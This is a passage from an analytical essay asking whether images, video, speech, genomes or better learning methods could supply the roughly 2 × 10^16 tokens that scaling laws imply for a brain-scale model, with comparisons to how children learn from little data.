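Nearly all of the difference comes from the 7 percent. Epoch AI multiplies YouTube's 14 billion videos by their average length of 615 seconds, gets 8.6 trillion seconds, and assumes that the rest of the internet adds little. It cites YouTube's share of traffic in support, but a share of 7 percent would suggest that the total is 14 times larger. However, most of the remaining traffic goes to search engines, shops and other sites with little video, so dividing by 7 percent probably overcounts. The true total is likely to be between the two estimates.

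Both estimates of images count pictures taken, many of which stay on people's phones. Neither total allows for a quality filter.

### The upper end of Epoch AI's range

Epoch AI also gives a range for all the data that developers could use by 2030, text included. It runs from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens, and 20 quadrillion is 2 × 10^16, exactly the brain-scale requirement. The report shows how one could reach the top:

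1. The indexed web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text. There are also 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, which adds 4 quadrillion, for a total of 6 quadrillion.
2. The stock doubles by 2030, to 12 quadrillion.
3. A quality filter removes 80 percent and leaves 2.4 quadrillion.
4. Developers train on what remains for ten epochs, which makes 24 quadrillion, or roughly 20.

This estimate uses a favourable value for every input. For example, it assumes a doubling, while Epoch AI expects text to grow by about 50 percent over the same period. Only 2.4 quadrillion of the tokens are distinct, which is 12 percent of the requirement. The rest are repeats, counted as if they were as useful as new ones.

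Repetition is worth less than that, especially for images. Khandelwal and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens of image data repeated up to five times and found that unlimited passes are worth at most 2 passes over fresh data. For audio the limit is about 2.8. They used sparse models, which seem to overfit faster on repeated data, so dense models might do better. With a limit of 2 for images and video, and the 2023 repetition formula for text, which makes ten passes worth 7.8, the best case becomes:

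(0.8 quadrillion × 7.8) + (1.6 quadrillion × 2) ≈ 9.4 quadrillion tokens

That is a little under half of what the brain-scale model needs, even with all the other favourable assumptions in place.

### How much of the requirement the stocks cover

The next table compares the raw image and video stocks with 2 × 10^16 tokens, first counting every visual token as one text token, then counting only one in ten.

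| Estimate | Tokens | Every token counts | One in ten counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, central values | 4.4 × 10^14 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Villalobos and colleagues, as published | 1.65 × 10^15 | 8% | 0.8% |
| The same, with 30 tokens per second of video | 4.35 × 10^15 | 22% | 2.2% |
| Epoch AI's images and seconds, at 1,024 tokens each | 2.05 × 10^16 | 102% | 10% |

In the last row, the shortage disappears because the same pictures are split into more tokens. This is a reason to distrust high token counts, since the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from experiments on text, and splitting a picture into more pieces gives a model little more to learn.

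Developers also limit how much of the training mix is visual. Epoch AI puts the share in current models at 10 to 40 percent. At 40 percent, a brain-scale model would train on 8 × 10^15 tokens of images and video. The other 1.2 × 10^16 tokens would have to be text, which is 40 times the effective stock of text.

### Whether pictures can stand in for text

Training on two kinds of data can help a model if they have something in common. It can also hurt, because both kinds compete for the same parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) put the two effects into one formula, based on over 250 experiments with seven kinds of data and models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters:

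loss on the pair = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure the competition between them, which shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. Mixing therefore tends to hurt small models but can help large ones. As a test, the team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on speech and text, and it did better than models trained on either alone. But the formula averages the loss over both kinds of data, and that average can fall without any improvement on text.

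A more direct test removes the images and keeps everything else the same. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of sparse models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Both models in a pair trained on 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of web pages and captions with images, but one received blank placeholders instead of the images.

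The images helped the model a great deal in predicting the text next to them. Blanking them out raised the loss on that text by 3.4 percent at the smallest computing budget and 8.1 percent at the largest. The images made almost no difference on plain text, where the gap between the two models ranged from −0.095 to +0.128 percent and averaged almost zero. Average scores on 15 text benchmarks were also about the same.

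If images could replace text, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that an extra 75 billion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.6 percent, though some of the 75 billion here were captions that both models read. If only one token in ten counted, the loss would fall by about 0.07 percent, which is within the scatter of the results. The experiment is therefore good evidence against counting every visual token as a text token, but it can't rule out counting one in ten.

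An earlier experiment by the same team suggests a similar rate for images and their captions together. Adding such material equal to 10, 20 or 30 percent of the plain text raised the total computation needed for a given text loss by 4.7, 9.8 and 16.9 percent. The computation spent on plain text fell by 5 to 10 percent, so the added material replaced some of the plain text. In the team's fits, the best number of text tokens grows as C^0.35, where C is computation. With that exponent, every six to eight tokens of added material saved about one token of plain text. The saving may come mostly from the captions and articles, since the images made no difference to plain text in the later test.

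The one clear benefit is in spatial reasoning. In both experiments, models trained on images did better on some puzzles posed entirely in words, such as solving a maze. The gains were most consistent in locating objects, navigation and planning, and less consistent in geometry and physical common sense.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, used a much larger share of visual data. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same text plus about 520 billion tokens of visual data. The model trained with raw video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model did, but a less familiar collection of notes slightly worse. Image captions did more harm than video, and Tong and colleagues suspect this is because captions read so differently from ordinary prose.

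They also compared the perplexity of models trained with equal computation. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. At 10^21 FLOP, the dense multimodal model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for the dense model trained on text alone. Among sparse models, the multimodal one did worse, at 12.3 against 12.0. Doubling the data by adding video or pictures seems to have little effect on how well a model predicts text.

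Khandelwal and colleagues found actual harm. They ran 268 experiments on sparse models with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters, trained on mixtures of text, images and sound, and fitted this formula for the effect of images on text:

effective text = text × e^(−0.558 × share of images in the mix)

Adding 100 billion tokens of images to a trillion tokens of text cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens. Sound had no stable effect on text, since the estimate changed sign depending on which model sizes were included.

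If a developer mixed 10^14 tokens of distinct web text with all 1.65 × 10^15 tokens of images and video, the images and video would make up 94 percent of the mix. By this formula, the text would then be worth only 59 percent of its token count. I would not rely on that figure, because when Khandelwal and colleagues checked nine predictions on new runs, the one clear miss was the text loss in a run where text made up only a fifth of the new data.

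The disagreement may come from what the models had to learn. The models in *More Than Seeing* only had to predict text. Khandelwal's also had to predict image tokens, which takes up parameters. Tong's generated images but had separate parameters for text and vision, or could learn to separate them. Larger models should suffer less from text and images competing for parameters, so the harm could be small at brain scale, but that would not mean pictures could replace much text.

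### Whether vision needs more data per parameter

If vision needs more data than language for a model of the same size, a brain-scale model could run short of pictures as well. Researchers have measured how the best number of tokens grows with computation for each:

| Study | Text tokens grow as | Visual tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | C^0.53 | C^0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, sparse | C^0.59 | C^0.64 |
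| Khandelwal and colleagues, sparse | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse | about C^0.35 | C^0.31 to C^0.38 |

In Tong's dense models, the best number of parameters (N) for vision grows with compute (C) as C^0.37. Visual data therefore has to grow as N^(0.63/0.37), or N^1.70, while text grows as N^1.13. The required ratio of visual data to text rises as N^0.57, so it is 51 times greater at a trillion parameters than at a billion. At 10^15 parameters, it would be about 2,600 times greater than at a billion if the trend held. The exponents for vision and text are closer together in the sparse models, which give a factor of only about 100.

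The other two studies find no such gap. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), which covers models with 0.3 billion to 4 billion active parameters, doesn't settle the matter either. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, it found that the number of tokens for dense models should grow as C^0.47, slightly slower than the C^0.5 that would keep tokens and parameters growing evenly. But according to *NaViL* (2025), it found that tokens should grow faster than active parameters in sparse models.

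These studies don't all measure the same thing. Tong and colleagues score how well a model generates images, while Wu and colleagues score only the accompanying text. Generating an image requires far more detail than describing one, so the need for so much data may be specific to image generation. Results for sound are just as inconsistent. Khandelwal and colleagues find that audio tokens should grow as C^0.38, while an earlier study they cite found C^0.58.

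### Transcripts, cameras and genomes

Transcribed speech is the only source here that certainly helps with language, because a transcript is text, but there is little of it. Epoch AI estimates that public audio that doesn't duplicate other sources totals 500 billion to a trillion seconds, which would make at most 3 trillion tokens of transcripts. If all 8.6 trillion seconds of YouTube video contained speech, transcribing them would add 26 trillion tokens, about as many as all the world's books contain. Even the larger estimate of 135 trillion seconds of video would give only 400 trillion tokens, or 2 percent of the requirement.

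Cameras could produce any number of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues note that manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020. These would capture about 2 × 10^17 seconds of video if they recorded non-stop for a year. At 22 tokens a second, 29 million cameras on robots, cars or buildings would be enough to record 2 × 10^16 tokens in a year, though most frames would look almost exactly like the one before. Tong and colleagues came closest to testing whether robot logs help with language. They trained a model on a mixture of text, video, captions and recordings labelled with a robot's movements, and it did slightly worse on text than a model trained on text alone. Ordinary video did help their models with a visual skill, predicting what a moving camera would see next.

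Genomic data looks even more plentiful, but nearly all of it is repetition. In 2015 Stephens and colleagues forecast that genomics would need 2 million to 40 million terabytes of storage a year by 2025. At four bytes per token, this is 5 × 10^17 to 10^19 tokens a year, at least 25 times the brain-scale requirement. But at most 0.4 percent of the human genome varies between people, and Epoch AI estimates that biological sequence databases would shrink to tens of trillions of tokens without duplicates, a fraction of a percent of the requirement. Villalobos and colleagues consider it an open question whether learning to predict DNA makes a model any better at language.

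## Whether a brain-scale model needs that much data

A person who read without pause for 80 years at 250 words a minute would read about 10^10 words, or 1.3 × 10^10 tokens. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses, or at least 10,000 for each of those words. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 10^15 parameters needs 1.5 million times as much text as that person would read.

Children learn language from far less data. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite studies in which children process syntax like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. That is half a percent of the non-stop reader's total, and the brain has at least 2 million synapses for each of those words.

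Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural network research, has made a similar comparison using seconds of life instead of words. A brain has about 10^14 synapses and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds, so learning would have to set the strengths of about 100,000 synapses per second. He concluded that people must learn mostly from what they see, hear and feel, because nothing else supplies that much information per second.

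The data requirement depends on which explanation is right. If people take in far more data than they seem to, the Chinchilla rule could still hold at brain scale. If they learn more from each word, a model might do so too, and it would then need less data. If brains have more synapses than their data can justify, there is no need to train a model with 10^15 parameters.

### Whether the senses supply the missing data

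The senses deliver about 10^7 bits a second by a common estimate. Over the waking hours of 80 years, about 1.7 × 10^9 seconds, that comes to 1.7 × 10^16 bits. At 16 bits per token, the rate Epoch AI uses for text, a lifetime of experience would equal about 10^15 tokens. A brain with 10^14 synapses would have ten tokens per synapse, half what the Chinchilla rule recommends, which would remove most of the anomaly.

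But the conversion treats every bit as if it were a bit of text, when most of what reaches the eye is the same as it was a moment earlier. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern Branwen, 2024) calls the raw rate meaningless for this reason, giving the example of somebody sitting in a room and staring at a screen. Epoch AI's rate for images, 22 text-equivalent tokens a second, gives only 3.7 × 10^10 tokens for a lifetime of seeing. Even 1,024 tokens a second gives 1.7 × 10^12, less than a ten-thousandth of 2 × 10^16. By another common estimate, people are consciously aware of only about 50 bits a second, or 5 × 10^9 tokens in a lifetime. The lowest and highest lifetime estimates differ by a factor of 200,000, so the bandwidth argument depends almost entirely on the conversion.

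People born blind are a better test. Vision supplies about nine tenths of the sensory bits by the usual estimates, yet people without it reach normal intelligence. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later earned a college degree and wrote books. A defender of the argument can answer that touch alone still delivers perhaps 10^6 bits a second. But under the Chinchilla formula, cutting the data to a tenth would more than double the data penalty, and blind people show no general deficit of that kind.

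If the argument were right, a brain-scale model would still need 2 × 10^16 tokens, and developers would have to get much of that data from video and sound. Experiments so far give little reason to expect this to work, since training on images has barely improved models' ability to predict plain text.

### Whether evolution did the pretraining

A newborn brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. On this view, childhood resembles the short final stage of a model's training, and the equivalent of pretraining happened during our ancestors' evolution. Many animals inherit skills, such as prey animals that can run within hours of birth.

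The genome is too small to hold the result of pretraining the way a model's parameters do. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most 6.2 × 10^9 bits. That is one bit for every 16,000 synapses at the low count, or every 160,000 at the high count. Much of the genome is also needed to build the rest of the body, and humans share nearly all of it with chimpanzees. Evolution could have passed on at most a tiny fraction of individual synapse strengths.

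Evolution could still have passed on a great deal of information. The genome has room for a network of about 390 million parameters at 16 bits each, and any amount of experience could have gone into choosing them. A short program can also specify a large structure, such as a pattern of wiring that repeats across the cortex. The cell machinery that reads the genome may hold further information that this count leaves out.

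The linguist Noam Chomsky argued for an inheritance of this kind in language. The sentences children hear fit endlessly many grammars, yet children settle on the same complicated rules, so he concluded that they must be born with constraints on which grammars to consider. Some researchers have claimed that Chomsky was wrong because language models learn grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that models do this reliably only with far more text than a child hears. They don't take this as proof that Chomsky was right, because a different kind of model might still succeed with less text.

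If evolution supplied the brain with knowledge, then a person's training data includes whatever shaped the genome, and the small number of words a person encounters in childhood is not evidence against the Chinchilla rule. If evolution instead supplied a good design for learning, the equivalent for a model would be a better architecture or training method. Researchers would have to find it, and more text could not replace it.

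### Better learning and better-chosen data

Children can choose what to learn by exploring, asking questions and ignoring what bores them, whereas a model trains on whatever text comes next. In theory, choosing can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line where the answer changes from no to yes, to within one part in a million. It would need around a million random examples before one was likely to fall that close, but only 20 if it could always ask about the middle of the remaining interval.

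Children don't actually choose this way. Branwen points out that they watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game largely at random, and that an adult who thought about it would learn faster.

The words children hear don't seem to be especially good training data either, at least for today's models. Bazin and colleagues compare models from several studies and find no consistent benefit from training on speech addressed to children. Two small models got the same grammar score after training on 4.3 million words each, one from conversations with children and the other from Wikipedia. Ordering the text from simple to complex, roughly as a child experiences it, hasn't consistently helped. But a transcript leaves out who is speaking and what they are pointing at, and children may depend on both.

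The remaining possibility is that the brain has a better learning rule. Models learn by backpropagation, which traces errors back through the network. Neuroscientists have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, starting with Donald Hebb's in 1949. According to Branwen, these rules do about as well as backpropagation at best. Hinton has suggested that GPT-4 may have a better learning algorithm than people do. The failure of the proposed rules to beat backpropagation shows that nobody has found a better rule, but the brain could still have one.

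Models also learn quickly after extensive training. A large language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and models have learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. People's apparent efficiency may partly be the same effect, since adults draw on decades of experience when they learn something new. But this can't explain how a five-year-old has learned a language from 50 million words.

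A more efficient learning method would help a developer long before it matched the brain. For a lifetime of reading to be enough data for 10^15 parameters under the Chinchilla rule, a model would have to learn as much from each token as models now learn from 1.5 million. A 67-fold gain would reduce the requirement to the effective stock of human text, and a 1,000-fold gain would reduce it to 2 × 10^13 tokens, less than Alibaba used for Qwen3.

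### Expensive experience and cheap synapses

Since C = 6ND, a developer who adds one percent more parameters (N) or one percent more text (D) adds one percent to the training computation. An animal has to spend twice as long growing up to double its experience, with more chances to die before it reproduces, whereas doubling its synapses mostly takes more food. Evolution may therefore have added synapses far beyond the point where a developer would stop adding parameters, in which case a brain would be a very poor guide to the best size for a model.

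The loss formula can show how unequal the prices would have to be. Suppose that one percent more experience costs an animal k times as much as one percent more synapses. The best split is then where the data term is k times the size term:

β × B/D^β = k × α × A/N^α

With the corrected Chinchilla constants, 10^15 synapses, and 1.3 × 10^10 tokens, the equation becomes 0.152 = k × 0.00102, so k is about 150. With 10^14 synapses, k is about 67.

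Food alone would make k about five, because the brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy and a longer childhood means feeding the whole body for longer. With k at five, the best amount of data for 10^15 synapses would be about 1.4 × 10^14 tokens, more than 10,000 times a lifetime of reading. The danger of a long childhood raises k further, and there may be a hard limit on how long an animal can stay immature. Still, to explain the brain's lopsided ratio fully, these other burdens would have to be some 30 times as great as the burden of food. The burden of gaining experience probably explains part of the ratio, but if brains follow anything like the formula for language models, it is unlikely to explain all of it.

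### The smaller model with the same loss

If the brain does have too many synapses for its data, a smaller model with more text could match it. The same formula gives the size. Take a model with 10^15 parameters and train it once on 10^14 tokens, roughly all the distinct usable text on the web. Its loss above the floor is:

482.01/(10^15)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(10^14)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0029 + 0.0158 = 0.0187

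More than four fifths of this comes from the shortage of text. In a compute-optimal model with the same total, the data penalty is α/β, or 0.951, times the size penalty, so:

size penalty = 0.0187/1.951 ≈ 0.0096

data penalty ≈ 0.0091

Solving each penalty for its own quantity gives:

N = (482.01/0.0096)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 3.3 × 10^13 parameters

D = (2085.43/0.0091)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 4.5 × 10^14 tokens

The smaller model has a thirtieth of the larger one's parameters and needs 4.5 times as much text. Training it takes 8.9 × 10^28 FLOP, about a seventh of the 6 × 10^29 needed for the larger one. The constants that Muennighoff and colleagues used give a similar answer, 2.4 × 10^13 parameters and 4.7 × 10^14 tokens. However, both sets of constants come from the same original experiments and could contain the same errors.

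Under the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, five passes over 10^14 tokens are worth 4.5 × 10^14 tokens of fresh text, which is just enough to supply the extra text the smaller model needs. Under Qin's formula, repetition adds only a tenth at this scale, and the smaller model would not have enough data.

The same calculation works for other amounts of text:

| Text for the model with 10^15 parameters | Loss above the floor | Parameters of the equal compute-optimal model | Its tokens |
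|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^10 tokens (a lifetime of non-stop reading) | 0.42 | 4.4 × 10^9 | 9.2 × 10^10 |
| 10^14 (distinct usable web text) | 0.019 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 4.5 × 10^14 |
| 3 × 10^14 (effective stock) | 0.013 | 8.4 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

In the first row, a model with 4.4 billion parameters does as well as a model more than 200,000 times its size. By the usual formula, training the larger model would also take about 33,000 times as much computation. If a brain learned from text the way a language model does, nearly all its synapses would be unnecessary.

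The equal-loss calculation is much more reliable for comparing two language models of the same design than for comparing a language model with a brain, because two systems with the same loss may have very different abilities. People are much more capable than a model with 4.4 billion parameters trained on 92 billion tokens, but the formula predicts loss, and people do badly on that measure. Branwen notes that even small language models such as GPT-2 seem to predict the next token better than people can, while doing far worse at almost everything else that people do.

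Present models are better evidence that 10^15 parameters is the wrong target. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, between a 150th and a 1,500th of the number of synapses in a brain, and it solves competition mathematics problems that most people can't. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. Developers have made up for the small size of present models with more text. Llama 3 trained on the equivalent of more than 1,000 lifetimes of non-stop reading, and Qwen3 on about 2,700. The argument about scarce experience predicts this exchange of parameters for data.

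Branwen points out that GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, by the low estimate, yet it seems to have more than a thousandth of a person's knowledge and skills. Either the brain needs many synapses to do what a model does with one parameter, or it uses most of its synapses for things a language model never attempts, such as controlling a body.

Human text would suffice if a model with 10^13 parameters could do what a brain does. Nobody knows yet how many parameters that would take, but each success of a model with around 10^12 makes it harder to argue that 10^15 are needed.

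### Whether the surplus makes learning efficient

Branwen proposes that the brain's surplus of synapses lets it learn from so little data. He rates this proposal "unlikely".

The idea starts from grokking, a behaviour that researchers have seen in small networks trained on simple arithmetic. The network first memorises its training problems and gets nearly all new ones wrong. If training continues long after that, it sometimes begins to get the new ones right, because it has replaced the memorised answers with a general method. Weight decay makes this more likely because it discourages memorising.

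In Branwen's account, ordinary language models stop at something like the first stage. They find a solution close to where they started, made of memorised text and statistical shortcuts, which works well on similar text. A better solution may lie much further away. To reach it, the network would need enough parameters to move smoothly between solutions and a learning rate high enough to throw it out of each one it settles into, which he calls catapulting. Such a network would remember few details and perform badly for most of its training. Branwen thinks this fits people, who forget most of their childhood and can't recite a page they have just read, whereas a language model can sometimes memorise a page after one pass.

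The conjecture contradicts the Chinchilla formula, in which the data penalty doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The nearest experiments don't strongly support it. Kim and colleagues found that strong weight decay and unlimited model size together helped only as much as having 2.29 times as much text. Branwen would answer that weight decay alone is probably too weak and that their largest model, with seven parameters per token, was far too small. He guesses that catapulting might begin at around 100 trillion parameters for a model with GPT-4's abilities, and he knows of almost no research on training models with more than 10 trillion.

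A direct test would take surprisingly little computation. He suggests training on around 100 million words, or 1.25 × 10^8 tokens. For a model with 10^15 parameters, one pass would cost:

6 × 10^15 × (1.25 × 10^8) = 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is only about a quarter more computation than Chinchilla's training used, and the largest known run used enough for more than 600 passes. Memory would be the harder problem, because the parameters alone would fill 2 petabytes at 16 bits each. Branwen suggests starting with arithmetic and small models instead, and looking for a training method that makes errors on the hardest problems fall faster as models grow. If the conjecture held at full scale, a brain-scale model would need less text than developers already use for quite small models.

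### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on the amount of text a child might encounter. The main category allows 100 million words, and a smaller one allows 10 million. In 2025 the organisers also limited most models to about ten passes over the text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word limits and adds a category for English, Dutch and Chinese.

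The best-known test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. People score about 0.9 individually. These are some of the results that Bazin and colleagues collected:

| Model | Words of training text | Test | Score |
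|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | BLiMP | 0.81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | BLiMP | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | BLiMP | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | PoSH-Bench | 0.65 |

GPT-BERT learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. In the second and third rows, it and GPT-2 had the same amount of text, so the gap of 0.11 comes from how the models learn. That gap is larger than the 0.05 that GPT-BERT gained from ten times as much text. PoSH-Bench covers rarer constructions that feature in the argument over innate grammar. GPT-2 did worst on the question-formation tasks, where it hardly beat chance, and going from 10 million to 50 million words of training text didn't help.

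The organisers are more positive about what a model can learn from so little data. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude from the first challenge that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in ways that resemble human learning. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but that all of them fell short of people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

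They also looked for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and found that it didn't emerge reliably with this little text. Earlier work had found that the circuits behind it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 40 to 80 times what a five-year-old has heard. Models seem to learn grammar from little text, but the flexible learning that makes large models useful still takes much more than a child gets.

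In 2025 the challenge let models learn from a teacher as well as from text. In the winning entry, a small model completed stories and a larger one scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained with a teacher generally did worse than those trained on text alone, so this kind of feedback hasn't yet reproduced whatever children get from conversation.

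Results for vision are more encouraging. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child, along with the speech the child heard. The model learned to connect some words with the things they refer to.

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained models with 170 million and 1 billion parameters on 868 hours of video from 34 children, a total of about three months of waking life. Each model receives one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and learns to predict the rest of the second frame. It can copy the appearance of objects from the first frame, so the visible patches of the second mainly show how things have moved.

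The researchers then tested the model on tasks it had not been trained for. To find the edges of an object, for example, they shifted one small patch of a picture and looked at which other parts the model moved with it. The model judged which of two points was further away with over 90 percent accuracy. It came close to systems trained on labelled examples at tracking movement and separating objects, though the best of those did better. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

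V-JEPA2, another method for learning from video, did much worse on the physics tests when trained on the same children's recordings, although it did well after training on its usual, much larger collection. Its poor result therefore can't be due to too little information in the children's videos. This is some of the clearest evidence that a better way of learning can replace a great deal of data. However, it covers only basic vision, and the physics tests didn't measure whether the model remembers objects that are out of sight. Aw and colleagues also compared their model mainly with other software, assuming that people would do these tasks almost perfectly.

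Most of these models also have the advantage of seeing their data repeatedly, which children lack. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) points out that earlier models trained on video from a child's viewpoint saw shuffled clips many times, while a child experiences each moment once and in order. BabyLM models may go over their text ten times. BabyLM's organisers originally justified this by saying that people return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues find no support for treating repeated training as equivalent to remembering.

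None of these experiments tests whether having far more parameters than training tokens would help. The larger GPT-BERT models in the 2025 challenge had about 120 million parameters, roughly one for each token of their training text, whereas a five-year-old has at least a million synapses for each token heard.
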